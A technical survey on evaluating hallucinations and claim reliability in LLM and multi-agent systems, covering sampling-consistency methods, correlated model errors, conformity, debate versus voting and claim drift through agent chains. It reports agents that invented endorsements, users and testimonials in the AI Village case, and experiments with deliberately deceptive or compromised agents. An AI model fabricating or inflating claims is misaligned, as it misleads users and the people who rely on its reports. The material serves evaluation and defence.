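Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. With 20 new answers per passage, SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 out of 100 on AUC-PR, which is higher when a method finds most of the false sentences without flagging many true ones. Flagging sentences at random would have scored 73.0 because so many of them were false, and GPT-3's own token probabilities scored at most 87.5. In a harder test of finding completely false sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random flagging.

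The method also worked with much less computation. It scored 92.5 on the main test when a small entailment model replaced the LLM judge. With four new answers instead of 20, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy

Suppose an evaluator runs the Aldermere system five times, and the final reports give the repair cost as £4 million, £4 million, £4 million, £2 million and £6 million. SelfCheckGPT gives the cost in the first report a score of 0.5, because two of the other four reports support it. The £6 million in the last report gets a score of 1, because none of the other reports support it.

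Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely the answers to a question spread over different meanings. Their method groups the answers so that any two in a group entail each other, and then calculates the entropy of the groups. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

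This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version, which weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, performed about equally well. For the five Aldermere reports, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32, or about 0.95 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all five figures were identical and 1.61 if they were all different.

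The entropy is calculated from all the runs' answers to the question "What will the repairs cost?", so a report of £4 million and a report of £6 million both get 0.95. To compare the two claims, an evaluator needs the share of runs that support each one.

The results also depend on how strictly the method groups answers. If a sixth run reported that repairs "may cost up to £4 million", that answer would form its own group, which is useful here because it keeps the analyst's error visible. But in one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method treated 1998 and 1 October 1998 as conflicting launch dates for a television service, and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

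The main tests covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. The average AUROC (here, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a right one) was 0.790. It was 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old.

Longer texts need another step because two versions can look inconsistent even if both are true. If a model rewrites a biography sentence by sentence, one version may describe the person's family where another describes their job. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into claims and have an LLM write questions that each claim would answer. For the claim that two piers are corroded, a question might be "How many of the Aldermere bridge's piers are corroded?" The model answers each question three times. The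 method then calculates the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averages the entropy over the claim's questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

### Which method works best for single claims

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* is the most informative recent comparison. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote biographies and texts about subjects such as chemical elements and mountains. Each model wrote one version of every text for checking and ten more as samples. An LLM then labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia.

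The simplest method counts how many samples support a claim. For a claim $s$ and samples $y_1$ to $y_m$, the score is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

where $p_e(y_j, s)$ is a small entailment model's estimate of the probability that sample $y_j$ entails the claim. A more elaborate method collects every distinct claim from all the texts, links each claim to the texts that entail it, and scores a claim by how central it is in the resulting graph. A third method writes a question for each claim, as in semantic entropy, and compares five new answers with a first one.

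The table shows the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best variant of each method. The last column applies the study's cost formulas to a text with 25 claims, which is about average.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra LLM calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support across samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph of claims and texts | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
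| Questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

Counting support was the best method or within 0.01 of the best for every model and dataset, at about a third of the graph method's cost. Taking more than five samples barely improved the results. The scores are good for ranking claims but not as probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true.

Questions worked poorly because the claims were too small. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer. The more specific question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims that each contained several facts, which probably explains much of their better result.

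Counting support also avoids matching claims between texts. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that one run may split, merge or restate a claim that another run expresses in a single sentence. The entailment model compares each claim with a whole sample, so the samples do not have to be split into claims.

A sample that never mentions a claim counts against it almost as much as one that contradicts it. This seems right for the biographies and science texts, because a variant that ignored samples that omitted the claim did worse in all ten comparisons. But agents may leave out a true claim for other reasons, such as a length limit, so two runs that omit the repair cost are much less worrying than two that give it as £2 million and £6 million. An evaluator of agents should therefore record whether each run supports, contradicts or omits the claim.

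Token probabilities require only one run, but they work poorly on long texts because they depend on length and phrasing. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, the average token probability of a biography had almost no correlation with its accuracy for the two Gemini models (0.03) and a moderate one for GPT-4o-mini (0.56) and GPT-4o (0.47). Averaging the claims' support scores gave correlations of 0.56 to 0.73. The study did not test token probabilities on single claims. For long answers about images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.56 for token probabilities and 0.75 for the best method that compares the meanings of several answers.

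Another option that takes little compute is to ask the model how confident it is. On single claims, this did better than the question method but worse than counting support. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training. They compared 24 methods on question answering and found that none was always best, though methods that combine several signals usually did well.

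### What to repeat in a multi-agent system

All of these tests ran a single model repeatedly on the same prompt, so only the model's random choices differed between runs. In a multi-agent system, the search engine may also return different pages, and each agent's wording affects what the next agent writes. An evaluator has to choose which of these sources of variation to hold fixed.

| What the evaluator repeats | What stays fixed | What can cause differences |
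|---|---|---|
| One agent on its saved inputs | The messages and tool results it received | That agent's random choices |
| The whole system on saved web pages | The task and the available evidence | Random choices by any agent, and the order of messages |
| The whole system on the live web | The task | All of these, plus changes to the web or the search engine |
| One agent with a reworded question | The meaning of the question | The agent's random choices and its sensitivity to wording |

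To find out where the £6 million came from, the evaluator could take the search agent's message from that run and give it to the analyst five more times. If the analyst's figure varies, the analyst's randomness is at least part of the problem. If the analyst writes £6 million every time, either the figure was in the message or the analyst consistently misreads the message. The evaluator can read the message to find out which.

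With more runs, an evaluator can measure how much each stage contributes. Let $X$ be the search agent's message and $Y$ the cost that the analyst reports. Then

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the total entropy of the reported cost, $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy when the message stays fixed, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part due to differences between messages. Suppose the evaluator saves the messages from all five runs and gives each one to the analyst five times. If the analyst reports the same cost every time it receives the same message, $H(Y \mid X)$ is 0 and all 0.95 nats come from the messages. If it gives the same mixture of costs whichever message it receives, all the variation comes from the analyst. With only five runs per message these estimates are rough, and small samples tend to make entropy look too low.

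An agent may search for something different when its run is repeated, so saving its original search results is not always enough. The evaluator then needs a saved collection of pages that agents can search freely. The evaluator must also clear the agents' memory and files between runs. Otherwise, agents in a later run can read what agents wrote in an earlier one, and agreement between the runs is not good evidence that a claim is reliable.

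In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models identical questions on behalf of users from different demographic groups and compared the facts in the answers. Unlike repeating one prompt, this can show that an answer depends on who asks, but it does not establish which answer is true.

Even the best current models are less consistent than their usual scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, arranged in groups of four related ones. The top five models were 96% to 98% accurate on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and related prompts. Much of this drop is expected, since four independent attempts at 97% accuracy would all succeed about 89% of the time. The stricter score also combines repetition with changes in the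 prompt, so it can't show which of the two caused a failure. Still, the drop illustrates why one correct run is weak evidence that an agent will be correct next time.

### Answers that change between days

Runs on different days are the hardest to interpret, because the facts may have changed or new evidence may have appeared. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Its staff assessed the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

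Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Outdated information was a recurring problem, as were answers that presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A consistency score could miss both problems, because a chatbot that repeats the same error every day is still consistent. The score would also penalise a chatbot for correctly changing its answer when a policy changes.

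In a separate trial, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing its fact checks and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. The models that had treated a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window as real all gave corrected answers after the fact check appeared. Corrected answers in the trial often cited Full Fact's articles, so new search results probably caused many of the changes. A method that compares only the answers cannot distinguish such changes from random variation.

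Some errors remained after the fact checks. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact does not mention asking each question several times before and after publication, so chance may explain some of the changes. OpenAI and Google objected that the tests used developer access instead of the ordinary consumer products. Google also said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. The objection about access matters less for evaluating agents, which developers commonly build on the same kind of access.

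Saved copies of the retrieved pages also help explain such changes. If two runs retrieved different pages and each report matches its own pages, the evidence changed. If the pages were the same but the reports differ, the agents are unstable.

### Errors that every run repeats

If all five Aldermere reports stated that repairs will cost £4 million, the entropy would be 0 and every run would agree with the claim, so it would get the best possible score despite being unsupported. *Too Consistent to Detect* examines such self-consistent errors, which are the main limit of every method that compares runs.

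Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model may sometimes name one variant of a protein as the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes another. They acknowledge that the method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception or makes the same reasoning mistake every time. Agents can also repeat an error because every run finds the same wrong page or receives the same faulty instruction. More runs don't expose these errors, but a different model might if it does not make the same ones.

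Consistency is usually defended as only a low-effort filter for choosing which claims to check against sources first. Manakul and colleagues' own results support using a source when a good one is available. When they compared GPT-3's passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with new answers, the score on the harder test rose from 53.2 to 65.3.

Counting support across runs works fairly well as a filter. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, removing the less consistent half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, the 50 kept included about 45 of the 72 correct ones, so the 50 removed included about 27 correct claims and 23 wrong ones. Deleting the inconsistent half would therefore lose more correct claims than wrong ones,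 but checking it against sources would find about 23 of the 28 errors with half the work of checking every claim.

Filtering claims by comparing repeated runs may take a lot of computation in multi-agent systems. Sampling a chatbot again takes a single call, but rerunning a research system may involve several agents and dozens of searches. Checking 25 claims against sources could easily take less computation than five complete runs. Rerunning only the last agent on its saved inputs takes much less, but can't reveal errors that were already in those inputs.

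Claims about an agent's own actions should skip the filter and go straight to the log check, because an agent may act differently in each run. For example, it may truthfully write "I opened the inspection report" in one run and leave that claim out of the next because it didn't open the report.

For other claims, the evaluator should check those with little support across runs, those that would do serious harm if wrong, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample gives an estimate of how many stable errors the filter misses. If 3 of 20 sampled claims are unsupported, the estimate is that roughly 15% of the claims that looked safe are unsupported.

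## What agreement between agents is worth as evidence

Evaluators often treat agreement between agents as a sign that a claim is true, because an agent with a different model or different documents might catch an error that every run of one system repeats. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the agents would be to agree if the claim were false.

### What a majority adds

Suppose an agent accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its acceptance then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4. If five such agents make independent errors and all accept the claim, their agreement multiplies the odds by $4^5$, or 1,024. An agent that only repeats another agent's verdict adds no evidence, because it would have repeated a wrong verdict too.

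When the five agents disagree, an evaluator can take the majority verdict, which is right if at least three agents are right. There are ten ways to pick three agents out of five, five ways to pick four, and one way to pick all five, so the probability is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.942$$

or 94.2%. Now suppose that on a random half of the claims, all five agents repeat one agent's answer. On those claims the majority is right only as often as that one agent:

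$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.942 = 0.871$$

The majority is now right 87.1% of the time. Adding more agents can't raise this above 90%, because accuracy on the copied half stays at 80%.

Copying reduces the reliability of unanimous verdicts most. If the five agents are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time. If they copy on half the claims, all five are right on 56.4% of claims and all five are wrong on 10.0%, so a unanimous verdict is right only 84.9% of the time. A four-to-one majority is right 98.5% of the time, because in this example the agents split only when they answered separately. Real copying is usually partial, so a split vote won't usually be more reliable than a unanimous one. But unanimity is weak evidence if the evaluator doesn't know whether the agents copied each other.

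### How often different models make the same mistake

Models can make the same mistakes without any contact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across pairs of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. After adjustment for accuracy and other features, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second.

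These figures probably overstate how often models share false beliefs. Question writers try to make wrong options tempting, which pushes even unrelated models towards the same one. Some answer keys also contain errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions that all 37 tested models missed and attributes some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

Measurements from 2026 still find that different models often choose the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 14 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, when about 5 would be expected by chance. The overlap was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 (10 of 15). For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be due to chance.

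Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested entailment judgements, which are what most claim checkers make. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged 1,000 pairs of texts. The reference was the majority label of 100 human annotators. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, into a number of independent votes:

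$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With $k = 9$ judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. The five agents that copy on half the claims have a correlation of 0.5, so they are worth 1.7 independent votes.

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the human annotators disagreed, so accuracy should be higher on clearer claims. But on three other datasets, including easier ones, the panel was also worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

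The average correlation between pairs of models can hide problems that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. Voting cannot produce the right answer to those problems, because no model offers it. At least one model answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, but when Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. Agents' messages are closer to free answers, so the second result is more relevant to them. Models that all fail an open question may still give different wrong answers, in which case the reader can see from their disagreement that some answers are wrong.

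For checkers, the most direct measure is how often two of them accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, that rate is

$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will agree in accepting 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

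Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* and observed the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families. They studied 15 open-weight models using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Pairing across families lowered the rate of shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. An evaluator choosing a second checker should probably care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

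### Why agents agree

These models worked separately, so none of the overlap came from copying. In a multi-agent system, agents can agree on a false claim for three reasons, and each needs its own test.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Several models remember the same wrong opening year for the bridge | Ask again with the source document in view |
| Shared evidence | Two agents read the same newspaper article, which gives the wrong cost | Give the agents different sources |
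| Copying | The writer repeats the analyst's figure of £4 million | Compare verdicts from before and after the agents exchange messages |

Using different models helps only with errors that come from shared training data, and only partly. Two unrelated models that accurately report the same wrong article will both repeat its error.

### How agents respond to a majority

Conformity experiments show a model other agents' answers and count how often it gives up its own. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it in 13.3% of trials on average, or 6.7% when they reasoned before answering. They adopted it in 16.7% of trials when told that their peers belonged to the same group as them, compared with 7.6% when told that the peers belonged to another group. Adding one peer with the right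 answer did not reliably help. When that peer came from the other group, conformity to the model's own group rose to 21.4%.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found that much of this effect doesn't require peers. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After a model had answered a question correctly, they inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer and asked the question again.

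| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

These rates are far higher than Soffer and colleagues', perhaps because Hu and Qu used small models and chose the wrong answer already most plausible to each model. Neither set of rates will apply directly to a working system. The comparison within Hu and Qu's experiment is more useful because it shows that repeated text can sway a model as much as several named speakers can. If one agent's claim appears six times in a shared history, it may persuade the others even though no other agent has endorsed it.

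An agent's final verdict may also not show what it would have concluded alone. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents yielding to a unanimous majority still represent their original premise internally. Evaluators usually can't inspect a model's activations, but they can ask each agent for its verdict before it sees the others' verdicts.

### Discussion compared with voting

Agents that discuss a question often do better than a single agent, but much of the gain may come simply from having several answers to choose from. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, comparing several forms of debate with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. The table gives average accuracy, using the form of debate that did best for each model.

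| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the difference between voting and debate came from one arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents only count answers. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of giving the right answer. On average, 60% of the answers it reads from the others will also be right, so adding them to its own leaves its expected belief in the right answer at 60%. A single debate can move the group toward or away from the right answer, but debates don't improve that belief on average. The argument is sound for agents that only count answers, but the model leaves out the possibility that an agent reads the others' reasons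 and spots a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that agents benefit from each other's reasons. *MADIAVE* (2025) compares methods for inferring product attributes, allowing ten calls to GPT-4o for each. Debate between two agents was 87.9% accurate, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a weighted vote that drew on an earlier debate scored 54.04% on a science test, compared with 52.53% for a simple vote of independent agents. The percentages fit a test of 198 questions, which would make the difference three questions. But in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), debate lowered accuracy in every comparison on the CommonSenseQA benchmark. A mathematical analysis in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) suggests that criticism can help in early rounds, but long debates disappoint because agents read increasingly similar messages, so their answers become more correlated and a vote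 between them is weaker evidence.

In most of these tests, every agent received the same question and information. The case for discussion is much stronger when each agent knows something the others don't.

### When the evidence is spread across agents

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents different parts of a story about an object that moves several times. No agent saw every move, but they could work out where the object ended up by combining what they saw. The agents voted privately before any contact, after reading each other's testimony, and after each of three rounds of discussion. The team ran 120 stories with each of three models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5.

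They then repeated the runs with one deceptive agent, which had seen the last move and gave a false account. The table shows how often at least three of the other four agents chose the right location. The middle row is derived from the changes that Yan and colleagues report.

| Stage | All agents honest | One agent deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 0% | 0% |
| After reading testimony | 61.7% | 12.2% |
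| After three rounds of discussion | 72.5% | 14.2% |

More than three quarters of the agents' first votes were "unknown", so a vote before they shared what they had seen would have been useless here. Reading the testimony produced most of the improvement, and the discussion added only about 11 percentage points.

The deceptive agent also reduced the group's accuracy mostly through its testimony. When it lied, a majority chose the false location in about half of the failures, and the group reached no consensus in the rest. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the other agents found the right location in 93 of 120 stories when this agent gave no testimony, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony and then left before the discussion. Another agent had also seen the last move and reported it truthfully, but the group endorsed the false account more often.

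Outside readers were more cautious and could help to stop a false consensus, but they could not correct it. Three extra agents that had seen none of the moves read the finished discussions. They reached a false majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, but found the right location about as often (in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants).

The stories were artificial, and the deceptive agent was one of only two witnesses to the decisive move. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so more careful agents might notice the conflict more often. Still, the result suggests that when a group depends on one agent for a piece of evidence, the number of agents that later agree shows little about whether that evidence is true.

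### Does hallucination spread like a disease?

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* models false claims as an infection that agents pass to each other. The probability that agent $i$ adopts claim $k$ from agent $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\beta_1 c_{j,k} - \beta_2 D_{ij} + \beta_3 S_{ij})$$

where $c_{j,k}$ is agent $j$'s confidence in the claim, $D_{ij}$ is the disagreement between the two agents, $S_{ij}$ is the influence that comes from their positions in the network, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Adding up these probabilities over the agents that each agent reads, and averaging over the group, gives a "reproduction number". If it is above 1, the model predicts that false claims will multiply.

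This formula is an assumption about how agents behave. The algorithm uses it to decide at random which messages an agent receives, so the reproduction number partly reflects the chosen formula. The reproduction number also depends heavily on the number of connections. In a group of six where every agent reads the other five, it exceeds 1 whenever the average adoption probability is above 20%, even if the agents correct many of the claims they adopt.

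The measured error rates are better evidence. Six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 questions over five rounds, and a verifier checked their claims. The amplification factor is the share of false claims in the last round divided by the share in the first. Without an attack, it was 0.94 in one analysis and 1.00 in another, so discussion did not increase errors. It rose to 1.12 when two compromised agents made matching false claims, 1.28 when one compromised agent inserted false claims at the start, and 1.45 when the verifier itself was biased towards accepting false claims. These results fit those of Yan and colleagues, where honest discussion helped and a deliberate falsehood caused harm, but they do not support the stronger idea that ordinary hallucinations multiply whenever agents talk.

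### Recording agreement for each claim

An evaluator should collect every agent's verdict on a claim before the agents read each other's messages and again at the end, and should log which documents each agent opened. For example, if five agents judge the claim "repairs to the Aldermere bridge will cost £4 million", and two of them have read a newspaper article that quotes the source document, the log should show that.

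| Agent | What it opened | Verdict before discussion | Verdict after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | Source document | Not verifiable | Supported |
| Analyst | Source document | Supported | Supported |
| Writer | Nothing | Not verifiable | Supported |
| Second analyst | Newspaper article | Supported | Supported |
| Reviewer | Newspaper article | Supported | Supported |

The final vote is five to none, but only three agents accepted the claim on their own, and all three relied on the same source, which does not support it. Two different web pages may copy the same press release, so pages that quote each other or share long passages should count as one source. If the origin is unclear, that should be noted in the record.

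An early verdict of "not verifiable" from an agent that has seen no relevant evidence, such as the writer, should not count as disagreement. When evidence is spread across agents, they can first exchange the relevant passages, with links to the originals, then each give another private verdict before discussing the claim. Sharing the original passages makes it harder for an agent to misreport what it saw. This order seems sensible given Yan and colleagues' results, but it is untested.

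The evaluator should publish the vote on each claim, because an average can hide disagreement about the most important one. If five agents all agree on 19 claims and split three to two on the twentieth, average agreement is 98%, even if the twentieth claim is that a bridge is unsafe. Checking a random sample of the unanimous claims against sources, as with claims that repeated runs agree on, gives a better estimate of their reliability than any calculation that assumes the agents make errors independently.

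Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some shared errors without labelling any claims. An evaluator gives two checkers a pair of statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "the Aldermere bridge opened before 1980" and "the Aldermere bridge opened in 1980 or later". If both checkers accept both statements, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. If they do this for 6 of 100 pairs, they jointly accept at least 6% of the false statements. The true rate may be much higher, because the test misses cases where both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one.

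## Following a claim as it passes from agent to agent

In 2025, a group of agents turned a charity's refusal into an endorsement. They were part of the AI Village, a project in which leading models, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Their goal was to reduce global poverty, so Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that helps people find benefits they qualify for, and the agents emailed charities to promote it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that one charity, Heifer International, replied with separate refusals to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

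Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet wrote that a senior director at Heifer had tested the tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it, and Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally. Opus had correctly understood the refusal it received, and its memory file contained both that refusal and Sonnet's claim.

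Checking the last email against Heifer's reply would show that the claim is false, but an evaluator has to compare successive versions of the claim to find which agent introduced the validation or the adoption. Passing claims along may not be the only cause of such errors. When the Claude agents later promoted a puzzle game, no agent gave them a false claim to start from, but they still invented users and testimonials, usually after five to ten fairly accurate emails.

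### Comparing two versions of a claim

The evaluator first extracts the claims from each message and matches each one to its earlier version. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, match claims by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The closest claim in the next message counts as the new version, and a claim without a close match counts as deleted. The evaluator can use similarity to find the new version but not to judge it, because "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is unsafe" probably have similar embeddings.

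Testing entailment in both directions between two versions of a claim shows what changed. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou) uses five labels, which the table applies to the claim "repairs may cost up to £4 million".

| Label | New version entails the old | Old version entails the new | Example of a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes | "The repair bill could be as high as £4 million." |
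| Expanded | Yes | No | "Repairs will cost £4 million." |
| Contracted | No | Yes | "Repairs may cost money." |
| Contradicted | The two conflict | The two conflict | "Repairs will cost at least £6 million." |
| Lost | No | No | "The council has set aside £4 million." |

Dropping "may" and "up to" counts as an expansion, even though it shortens the sentence, because the agent is now making a stronger claim.

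In the Aldermere chain, the analyst introduced the error in the cost claim and the writer repeated it, so the writer's version is expanded compared with the source but equivalent to the analyst's. An evaluator therefore needs to compare the claim at each step with both the original and the preceding version. The writer's claim that inspectors found the bridge unsafe is labeled "lost" when compared with the report of corrosion in two piers, since neither entails the other. In the AI Village, "Heifer declined but validated our tool" expands Heifer's refusal, and "Heifer is deploying our tool" contradicts it.

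Cao and Dou assign these labels using probabilities from a small entailment model. They label a version a contradiction if its contradiction probability is at least 0.65, and an entailment if its entailment probability is at least 0.30. They test for contradiction first, so that a version that rejects the original does not count as an expansion of it. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on 145 outputs, which an LLM had labelled and a person had corrected. They do not report that accuracy or test the thresholds on other outputs, so small differences between their percentages mean little.

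### Unsupported claims through five agents

Cao and Dou passed claims through chains of five agents. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and were all labeled "not enough info", which means that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted them. Each agent wrote "a concise verified summary" for the next, although no agent received any new evidence. Five small open-weight models (4 to 8 billion parameters) each had a chain in which the same model filled all five stages. Another chain used all five models in a fixed order.

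In the baseline, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other condition, each agent also received a provenance record containing the claim's support status, source, evidence and path through the chain. It had to return the claim and the record as JSON. The table shows the results at stage five, with each claim compared to the original.

| | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Five models, text only | Five models, with record |
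|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contracted | 3.9% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| Unsupported detail | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The last row measures how much of an output goes beyond the original. Simple rules split the output into units at sentence boundaries, semicolons, line breaks and joined clauses. A unit counts as supported if the original claim or the supplied evidence entails it with a probability of at least 0.50. The measure is then

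$$\text{unsupported detail} = \frac{\text{unsupported units}}{\max(\text{all units},\ 1)}$$

Suppose an agent receives "the Aldermere bridge opened in 1974" and writes "the Aldermere bridge opened in 1974 and carries a railway". One of the two units is new, so the output scores 0.5. The score would be the same whether or not the bridge carries a railway, because the measure compares the output only with what the agent received. A unit that contradicts the original also counts the same as one that adds to it.

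In the text-only chains with a single model, most of the loss happened at the first agent, which left 74.7% of claims equivalent. The next four agents lowered the share by another 12 points. In the chain of five models, the first agent, Qwen3 8B, kept 93.5% of claims equivalent, but the share later fell from 79.3% to 41.6% in a single step, when Mistral 7B rewrote the text. These results don't show that mixing models causes drift, because Mistral 7B alone could explain most of the difference. It was always fourth in the chain, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position.

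The improvement with the record is very large, but it may have little to do with provenance. An agent that receives a claim in a labelled field and must return it in a labelled field can copy it, and the results suggest that the agents did. In the chain of five models, all claims were equivalent to the originals for the first three stages, and the average distance between the embeddings of the original and the new version was 0.000. Summaries in an agent's own words would almost certainly have produced at least a small distance. A control condition that gave agents the same JSON format with only the claim in it could test this explanation, but Cao and Dou did not run one. They list testing the components separately as future work.

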